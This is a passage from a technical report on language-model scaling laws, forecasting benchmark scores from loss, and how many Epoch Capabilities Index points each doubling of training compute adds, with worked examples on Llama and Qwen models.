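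### Where the exponents come from

Researchers have mostly measured the exponents without being able to derive them. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that simple theory suggests about 0.5 for both α and β, which would mean each doubling of compute cuts reducible loss by 16 percent. They measured values well below 0.5.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two properties of text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−c. Uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as the number n of known preceding tokens grows, roughly as n^−g.

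A model can learn from a correlation only if it is larger than the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√D. The longest distance over which the model can use correlations therefore grows as D^(1/(2c)). Substituting this distance into the formula for uncertainty shows that reducible loss is proportional to D^(−g/(2c)). This gives a data exponent of g/(2c) without fitting anything to the loss curve.

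The prediction matched training runs of two versions of the Transformer on Wikipedia articles and simple children's stories. This suggests that the exponent depends largely on the text, at least among deep networks that quickly learn whatever lies within the usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallower designs to do worse, and exponents do differ between some architectures. Their theory covers only models limited by data, so it cannot give the return to compute without a matching derivation of α.

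### How far small experiments predict large ones

The best recent result comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models. Before training its largest model, Marin published a forecast of the model's final loss, using a scaling law fitted to much smaller runs of the same recipe. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss at 10²³ FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the law. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a 300-fold increase takes about three and a half years.

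Forecast accuracy depended heavily on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts for seven held-out runs from the same project. The team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, and a plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149. Under the refitted law, a doubling at 10²² FLOP lowers loss by about 0.038 nats, so these errors correspond to roughly half a doubling and four doublings. This conversion is loose because the refitted law and the held-out runs used different text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness in the Chinchilla formula using the original Chinchilla data. The formula fits the full set of runs well, but its predictions of large runs from small ones become less accurate as the gap in compute widens.

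Leaving out the floor causes even larger errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to the five smallest models of the Pythia family, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and extrapolated to the larger ones. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from 22 percent to 6 percent for one version of the family and to 10 percent for the other.

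Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws hold for models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after an extensive search for good training settings. They saw no law when they tried 4 settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so poor tuning hurts them more and makes the return to compute look larger than it is.

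Careful tuning doesn't remove statistical error, which grows as the forecast extends further from the data. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on independent samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart at larger scales, because the predicted loss there approaches the estimated floor, which varied widely between samples.

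## How does a lower loss turn into a higher benchmark score?

A scaling law for loss predicts a model's loss but not how many questions it will answer correctly, so researchers usually forecast benchmark scores in two steps. They train small models with the same recipe and fit a curve from training compute to loss, then another from loss to benchmark score. To forecast a large model's score, they predict its loss with the first curve and convert that loss into a score with the second.

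The loss in the middle can be the ordinary loss on general text. Many researchers prefer the answer loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. The second curve is usually logistic:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−k × (L₀ − L)))

Here L is the loss, g is the score from random guessing, and k is the steepness of the curve. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and 100 percent. When the loss is well above L₀, the score stays near g. As the loss falls, the score climbs fastest around L₀ and then levels off near 100 percent.

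Meta used this method to forecast the benchmark performance of the largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each and fitted a straight line to their answer loss against the logarithm of compute. The final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of these runs, or 12 doublings. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was slightly below the model's actual score.

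That success covers only one benchmark. Meta fitted the S-curve in the second step to its older Llama 2 models as well as the small ones. The Llama 2 models had used far more compute, and they helped determine the upper part of the curve, where the forecast lay.

A wider test gave larger errors. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, trained nine models at ByteDance and used the eight smaller ones to forecast the scores of the largest, which had 70 billion parameters. Forecasts that used loss as an intermediate step were off by an average of 5.3 percentage points across eight benchmarks, and the largest error was 9.4 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

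### Why a doubling has no fixed value in points

Replacing the score p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns the logistic curve into a straight line. With no guessing, the log-odds equal k × (L₀ − L), so equal drops in loss raise the log-odds by equal amounts.

If a doubling of compute adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a right answer, it multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, whatever the starting score.

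| Score before | Odds before | Odds after | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.087 | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 29.2% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 6.6 | 86.8% | 6.8 |
| 95% | 19 | 31.3 | 96.9% | 1.9 |

For small changes, the gain in points is roughly p × (1 − p) times the gain in log-odds, where p is the current score as a fraction, so a given gain in log-odds adds the most points when the score is 50 percent. Points gained per doubling on one benchmark are therefore not stable, though log-odds gained per doubling may be, but only under certain conditions.

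The researcher has to correct for guessing before converting a score to log-odds. On a test with four options per question, a score of 30 percent is 5 points above chance, or 6.7 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of that 6.7 percent raises the test score to about 33 percent. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of the raw score would raise it to 41 percent, overstating the gain nearly fourfold.

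The loss also has to fall by the same amount with each doubling. General loss doesn't under the refitted Chinchilla law, where each reduction is 11.6 percent smaller than the one before. If the loss-to-score curve is logistic, the gain in log-odds shrinks at the same rate. The table starts from a score of 5 percent and a first doubling that adds 0.5 to the log-odds.

| Doublings | Score if every doubling adds 0.5 | Score if each gain is 11.6% smaller than the last |
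|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 39% | 28% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 73% |

In the last column the gains add up to at most 4.3 log-odds, so the score would never pass 80 percent. Meta's straight line for answer loss corresponds to the middle column. That line can't continue forever, since a loss cannot fall below zero, but it may hold over the range a forecaster needs. Data covering one or two doublings would barely distinguish the two columns.

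### How often scores are predictable

Several researchers have found that scores follow compute or loss closely enough to forecast. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, summarise a 2024 study in which David Owen examined two broad collections of tasks, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MMLU. Owen found that scores followed a predictable S-curve, with smaller errors when the fit included more models.

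*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses published scores for many model families instead of training new models. It extracts a few underlying dimensions of capability from those scores, then uses compute to predict a family's position on these dimensions, and that position to predict its score on a further task. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-curve on these dimensions, and weaker models were enough to forecast them. The method needs existing models with scores on several benchmarks, so it can't predict how a new training recipe will perform before anyone has trained a model with it.

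Gadre and colleagues used the 104 models from their overtraining experiments to relate loss to scores. Their formula has the form

score = a × exp(c × L) + b

where L is the validation loss, measured on text held back from training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If the formula holds, the score is a straight line when plotted against exp(c × L), and a researcher can extend that line to larger models. They found a close relation for the average over many tasks.

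Single tasks are much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted the 46 tasks from those experiments by the shape of their trends. Only 18, or 39 percent, showed smooth improvement that was close to a straight line after the transformation. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

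The 39 percent figure describes one set of tasks and fairly small models, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Sudden jumps also count as failures to fit a straight line, although an S-curve might fit some of them. The figure is consistent with the finding about averages, because irregularities on separate tasks partly cancel out, but it shows that a forecaster can't assume a smooth trend on any particular benchmark.

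Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the set-up could reverse a comparison. They compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of web text and other sources, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama seemed to give better scores at a given loss when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their scores were the same.

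They then compared ten tasks that also appear in DataDecide, a separate set of training experiments. Three showed different trends in the two sets. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one set but improved smoothly in the other, where each question had more answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but the trend appeared with a wider range of models.

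### Why the link between loss and score breaks

#### Scoring rules

Many benchmarks give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model must get all of them right. If its chance of getting a token right is the same for each token and independent of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
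|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 40 to 60 percent, the score hardly moves, even though the improvement is large. A later rise from 80 to 95 percent lifts the score so much that it looks like a sudden new ability. A measure that gave partial credit would show steady progress throughout.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent and the three wrong ones 30, 20 and 10 percent, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 45 percent but one wrong option 50 percent, so it picks the wrong one. The loss on the correct answer fell from 0.92 to 0.80 nats, and the score fell from 1 to 0. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to predict how probability moves among the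 wrong options, which can't be worked out from the loss on the correct answer.

A model can improve without its benchmark score rising. In *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), models with the Mamba design, an alternative to the Transformer, never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, but their loss on the correct answers still fell along a smooth curve.

Lourie and colleagues note that performance on some tasks still jumps when the scoring rule is changed. For these tasks, results from models below the threshold may be of little use in predicting where it lies.

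#### Questions of unequal difficulty

The loss-to-score curve uses an average loss, but a model can score very differently on two benchmarks with the same average loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on one question and 4 on another. The probability of a right answer is e^(−loss), which is 90 percent for the first question and 2 percent for the second, so the expected score is 46 percent. If the loss were 2.05 on both questions, the average loss would be the same but the expected score would be 13 percent. Xu and colleagues use this gap to explain why a single curve fits mixed benchmarks badly.

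Differences in question difficulty also make the gain in log-odds per doubling of effective compute unstable. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each question its own S-curve. In a simple version, the log-odds of answering a question correctly equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose each doubling adds 0.5 to ability, and half of a benchmark's questions have difficulty −3 while the other half have difficulty +3.

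| Ability before | Score before | Score after one doubling | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.3% | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 6.2 | 0.36 |

At ability 0, the model gets most of the easy questions right but is far from solving the hard ones, so the score seems to stall when ability rises by 0.5. At ability 3, it starts to solve the hard questions, and the same rise gives four times the return in log-odds. The return would be steadier on a benchmark whose questions were similar in difficulty or spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty.

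#### Training data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested which design choices change the relation between one loss and another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and fitted

L_test = K × (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

L_val is the loss on general text, and L_test is the answer loss on benchmark questions. E_val and E_test are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. Researchers changed one part of the training recipe at a time and checked whether the new models still fell on the original curve.

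Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually moved it only slightly, as did replacing a Transformer with Mamba. Model size and optimiser settings had little or no effect. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore have similar answer losses, even if their designs differ.

In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on this result to compare designs by loss alone. They checked it by plotting accuracy against loss for two versions of the Transformer trained on the same data, and the points for both followed the same trend. They warn that the method fails when the data change.

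Xu and colleagues report exceptions even among models trained on the same data. At equal training loss, their smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones on CEval, a Chinese-language exam benchmark. Also at equal loss, models trained with a constant learning rate scored higher on GSM8K than models whose learning rate fell during training. The two sets of results are compatible because Mayilvahanan and colleagues mainly measured answer loss, while Xu and colleagues measured accuracy. Two models with the same average answer loss can still get different numbers of questions right, for the reasons above.

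Even the proportions of the text sources in a data set affect benchmark scores. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same design and text sources, but mixed the sources differently. At equal compute, the two series had different scores on BBH and on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. A curve from compute to score therefore applies to only one data mixture, and a developer who improves the mixture needs a new curve.

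### Better ways to forecast scores

Each step of the two-step method has its own error, and a steep S-curve magnifies errors from the first step. In the worked example, the doubling that added 0.5 to the log-odds would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.018 nats, so a loss forecast that was off by 0.018 nats would put a mid-range score forecast off by 12 points. One remedy is to forecast the score without forecasting the loss first.

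Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score after removing the effect of guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The team at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, using a fixed number of tokens per parameter. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average for larger models. Two-step forecasts, which predict loss and then convert it to a score, were off by 4.4 points when the conversion was a straight line and 4.7 when it was a logistic curve.

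The test extrapolated over only 2.7 doublings, since the largest model used 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Training data also mattered. Models trained only on C4 still improved with scale at general question answering, but their scores in mathematics and code stayed near chance.

The direct formula and the logistic curve also imply different gains per doubling of effective compute, although in the table both add the same number of points at a score of 50 percent.

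| Score before | Gain with a constant 0.5 log-odds per doubling | Gain under the direct formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| 20% | 9.2 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The two are close from 50 percent upwards, where the direct formula implies nearly constant log-odds per doubling, but they differ by more than a factor of two at 5 percent. Log-odds are therefore a safer unit for scores in the upper half of a benchmark's range than for scores near the bottom. Low scores are also the noisiest, which is why Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs less than 5 points above chance from their fits.

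#### Grouping questions by difficulty

Because benchmark questions vary in difficulty, Xu and colleagues forecast similar questions together. They gave each question to each small model 100 times and recorded how often the model succeeded. They clustered questions whose success rates rose in a similar way as models grew, and fitted a separate curve to each cluster. They set aside clusters with no usable trend, such as those on which the small models showed no progress. They then converted the forecast for the remaining questions into an estimated score on the full benchmark, using a curve calibrated on existing models.

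The table compares the errors of their method, in percentage points, with those of two simpler ones for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Forecast through loss | One direct curve from compute to score | Questions clustered by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| MATH | 7.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| BBH | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 5.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| MBPP | 5.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
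| AGIEval | 1.4 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| DROP | 5.4 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Average | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Clustering had the lowest average error and the lowest maximum error, though it wasn't best on every benchmark. Its advantage shrank when Xu and colleagues reused the clusters for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The average error rose to 3.1 points and the maximum to 8.1, compared with an average error of 4.0 points for a single direct curve. Clusters made with one model design seem to transfer only partly to another.

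#### Weighting tokens by relevance

Ordinary loss counts every token equally, including many that have little to do with the ability a benchmark measures. Ge and colleagues instead gave each token its own weight. They fitted an S-curve that predicts benchmark scores from the weighted loss, adjusted the weights to reduce the remaining error, and repeated both steps. Using 550 text examples and more than 50 open models, they report a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical miss of about 3 points. The method fits the weights to known benchmark scores, so it needs models that already show some ability on the task.

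*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model predicts the steps of a worked solution, giving more weight to informative tokens. It tested 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult questions in mathematics, science and programming. The models' ranking by loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking by score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A weighted combination of token measures raised the correlation to 0.81 on tasks not used in the fit. In a separate test, a measure of this kind roughly halved the error of forecasts that extrapolated to 18 times the compute of the observed training steps.

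*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its token-level losses and earlier scores. The paper argues that logistic laws are too rigid because they predict scores from average loss alone and use the same S-shape for every task. The network's forecasts may be more accurate, but they don't provide a single number for the return per doubling.

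### Scores after post-training

Most of these experiments test models straight after pretraining, the initial training to predict text. Post-training can raise scores without changing the pretraining loss.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high scores can go after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, using thousands of open models. For a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it estimates an attainable score of 54 percent on the hardest MATH problems and 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

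Post-training helped more on some tasks than on others. On MMLU-Pro, models straight after pretraining were already close to the curve. On MATH and IFEval they were far below it, so their scores would badly underestimate what compute makes possible. Larger pretrained models also sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, whereas the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

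Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to older models and checked it on newer ones. It stayed fairly stable on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable MATH score at fixed compute kept rising. The check was loose, because the curve was meant to have 98 percent of models below it but counted as stable even if up to 4 percent of new models exceeded it.

Pretraining loss may still predict how well a model performs after further training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers. Among models given the same amount of reinforcement-learning compute, those with lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher afterwards, and this relation became more regular as that compute increased. The benchmark was of intermediate difficulty, and none of the models had reached its ceiling.

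### What a doubling is worth on one benchmark

A forecast of benchmark scores depends on whether the gain per doubling is assumed to be constant in percentage points or in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate a gain of about 0.24 log-odds per doubling on MMLU-Pro. At that rate, a rise from 60 to 80 percent takes about 4.1 doublings, an average of 4.9 points per doubling. If the gain stayed at 4.9 points, going from 80 to 95 percent would take about 3 more doublings, but at a constant 0.24 log-odds it takes 6.5. If effective compute doubles 3.8 times a year, that is 1.7 years instead of 0.8.

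Forecast errors also need to be converted from points to doublings. ByteDance's loss-based forecasts had an average error of 5.3 points, which equals about 0.9 of a doubling near a score of 50 percent but 3.4 doublings between 90 and 95.3 percent. A forecast can therefore look accurate in points and still be far off in compute. Scores in the middle of a benchmark's range give the most reliable estimates of the return per doubling.

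Changes in data are harder to handle because they alter the relationship between loss and score. Suppose a developer finds a data mixture that leaves general loss unchanged but adds 0.48 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro. At 0.24 per doubling, this equals the gain from two doublings, or four times the compute. A forecaster who measures algorithmic progress by loss would record no gain, while one who measures it by the benchmark would record a fourfold gain. Forecasters therefore shouldn't multiply doublings of effective compute calculated from loss by a gain per doubling calculated from scores, unless the data mixture is the same in both.

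## How much does each doubling raise a combined index of benchmarks?

Within a model family, each doubling of training compute adds roughly 3 points on the ECI, though estimates run from 1.4 to 4.6. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

A combined index is useful because a single benchmark measures gains over only part of the range of compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 3.6 points per doubling. An index can cover a wider range by using easy benchmarks to compare weak models and hard ones to compare strong models.

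### How the index puts benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. One equation then predicts every score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope is how quickly the score changes with capability around that point, and it is shallow when the questions vary widely in difficulty.

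Testing the same model on two benchmarks makes it possible to compare their difficulties. Suppose both slopes are 1, and a model scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark and 12 percent on a hard one. Its capability is then 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 4 units apart. If a stronger model scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 4 units above the easy one's. The equation therefore predicts that it would score 98 percent on the easy benchmark, even if nobody has tested it there.

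Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models are hard to place on the scale. The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

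The fit does not use training compute, so if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, that is a finding about the models, not an assumption of the method.

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, but Claude models do better than the equation predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent refit, uses four dimensions instead of one. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and fitted the rest, the estimated yearly progress of the best models ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units, with a median of 0.54. The choice of benchmarks probably makes the return per doubling uncertain by a similar proportion.

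Epoch AI has since expanded the index, and its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the questions. It also takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, so a model's score on the index can include gains from compute used to answer questions, which training compute doesn't count.

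The current version uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report on this change to 4 November 2026.

The same gain on the index also has different effects on different benchmarks because their slopes differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 3 points per doubling, that is about 12 doublings of compute for WeirdML and 4 for ARC-AGI.

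### The return within model families

To relate the index to compute, Ho and colleagues used the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The slope within a model family gives k, the gain per natural-log unit (a 2.72-fold increase in compute), and each doubling adds 0.69 × k.

These gains are in the paper's original units, which we can convert to ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 in the original units and 130 on the ECI, while GPT-5 has 2.65 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points. The paper lists GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but Epoch AI wrote in a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the 150 anchor was GPT-5 at medium. This mismatch makes little difference, since a straight line through 17 models that appear on both scales also gives about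 24 points per unit.

| Models used | k | Original units per doubling | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.125 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.139 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.083 | 2.0 |
| Average of these three families | 0.168 | 0.116 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (from the analysis that kept distilled models) | 0.15 | 0.104 | 2.5 |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 0.152 | 3.7 |

The pooled figure includes gains from better methods, so it overstates the gain from compute. Ho and colleagues report it as a check because it draws on many more models.

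Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure because it is much lower than the other two and implies algorithmic progress far above the central estimates in earlier research. Distillation could explain the low figure, but as far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller models. Disagreement with earlier estimates is a weak reason to reject a measurement, especially when those estimates are uncertain. The published scores suggest another explanation.

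### A worked example with Llama models

Epoch AI published the following scores and 90 percent intervals using data from 1 September 2026, before the report on the Bayesian method. It calculated the intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data.

| Model | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 89.3 to 105.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 113.6 | 106.0 to 117.5 |
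| Llama 3.1 8B | 115.4 | 104.2 to 121.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 125.5 | 120.1 to 127.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |

*LLM progress* gives training sets of about 2 trillion tokens for the larger Llama 2 models and about 15 trillion for the larger Llama 3.1 models. Meta trained all the models in each family on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of compute between two models in a family equals the ratio of their parameter counts.

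| Step | Compute ratio | Doublings | Gain in ECI points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10 | 3.32 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 8.75 | 3.13 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 5.79 | 2.53 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Llama 3.1 gains 3.2 points per doubling from 8B to 70B, close to the 2025 estimates for the two older families. Only the step to 405B gives an unusually low gain per doubling. The low k for Llama 3.1 may therefore come from its largest model, which used far more compute than any model in the older families.

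The 4.6 for Llama 2 is probably a little high, because it is based on only the smallest and largest models. Llama 2 34B scores 104.6, slightly below the 13B model at 105.6. A line fitted to all four sizes rises by 3.8 points per doubling.

#### How much of the fall could be noise

The estimated return per doubling depends on whether the errors in different models' scores are related. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the gain between two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. If they are fully shared, all five scores sit towards the low or high ends of their intervals together, so much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The table shows the return in each case.

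| Step | Central estimate | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 4.6 | 1.5 to 7.6 | 3.7 to 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 3.2 | 0.6 to 6.9 | 1.9 to 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.6 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

If the errors are independent, a constant return of 3 points fits all three steps. The fall from 4.6 to 1.4 could then be entirely noise, but the 90 percent range for its size barely includes zero. If the errors are fully shared, the return on the last step is at most half the return on the first.

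The errors are probably partly shared across models. Epoch AI fixes the scale at 130 and 150, and the intervals tend to widen for models further below 130, as we would expect if resampling stretched or compressed the whole lower part of the scale. Noise could easily explain the difference between the first two steps, but it explains the low return at 405B less convincingly.

#### Other explanations for the fall

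Training every size on the same text could also flatten the curve, as described earlier for Llama 3.1. We can check this with the refitted Chinchilla law by replacing each model's raw compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss. The three returns become 3.6, 2.1 and 1.1 points per doubling. All three are lower because Meta overtrained the small models most, which puts the small and large models further apart in equivalent compute than in raw compute. But the last return is still about 30 percent of the first, as it was before the correction. The correction is uncertain for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

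Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models show a similar fall. If all sizes had the same amount of training data, the models gained 4.7 points per doubling from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (ECI scores of 102 to 113), but 3.0 from 7 to 32 billion (113 to 119). The Llama models gained 4.6 and 3.2 points per doubling over similar parts of the index.

This similarity suggests that the return may depend on a model's position on the index. Either doubling compute really adds less capability at higher levels, or the index spaces weak models too far apart. These scores can't distinguish the two explanations. The Qwen evidence is also limited because the intervals are wide and, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their field.

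### Where the figure of 6.5 comes from

Cunningham and colleagues use about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute (6.5 per natural-log unit). The 2025 family average, rescaled, is 2.8 points per doubling (4.0 per natural-log unit). Two differences account for most of the gap.

The choice of models is the larger reason for the gap between 4.0 and 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues regressed the ECI on log compute across models, not within a family, so their slope has the same upward bias as Ho and colleagues' pooled estimate. That estimate converts to 5.3 points per natural-log unit, about halfway from 4.0 to 6.5.

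The spacing of the index has also changed since 2025. In the September 2026 scores, lines through the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models rise by 3.8 and 2.4 points per doubling, while the 2025 values of k convert to 3.3 and 2.0. The newer slopes are about 14 and 22 percent steeper for the same models, apparently because the newer fit puts weak models further below strong ones. Raising the pooled slope of 5.3 by the average of these percentages gives about 6.2 points per doubling.

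| Estimate | ECI points per natural-log unit | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Family average, 2025 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| All models pooled, 2025 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Pooled, adjusted for the newer spacing | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The remaining difference is small, and reasoning models may explain it. They score well for their training compute and became common only after most of the models in the data were released. Adding them at the high-compute end would steepen a single line fitted to all the models.

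Cunningham and colleagues need the capability gain from effective compute alone, because their model accounts for algorithmic progress separately. A figure that includes better methods is therefore wrong for their purpose. With the 2025 family average, one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 25 percent, rather than 15 percent, for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

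They also treat the return as roughly constant, because the index rises almost linearly with log compute across many orders of magnitude. But a trend pooled across model families can look straight even if each family's curve flattens. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scores slightly higher than Llama 2 70B, so the newer family starts about where the older one ends. Joining the two makes the combined trend look steadier than either family's own curve.

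### Standard deviations per tenfold increase

The ECI has no direct link to human ability. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt instead measures capability gains in standard deviations of skill among people in a profession. He estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, or 0.36 per doubling. If skill follows a normal distribution, one doubling would take an AI from the 50th percentile of a profession to about the 64th, or from the 98th to the 99th.

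The estimate assumes that only part of the tenfold increase goes into making the AI more capable. The increase also allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast. The estimate therefore isn't directly comparable with the ECI returns, which describe what happens when all the extra compute goes into a better model.

Greenblatt's main evidence is the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams with known distributions of human scores. He converted each model's percentile into standard deviations from the human average and took the difference.

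| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| SAT reading and mathematics | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 |

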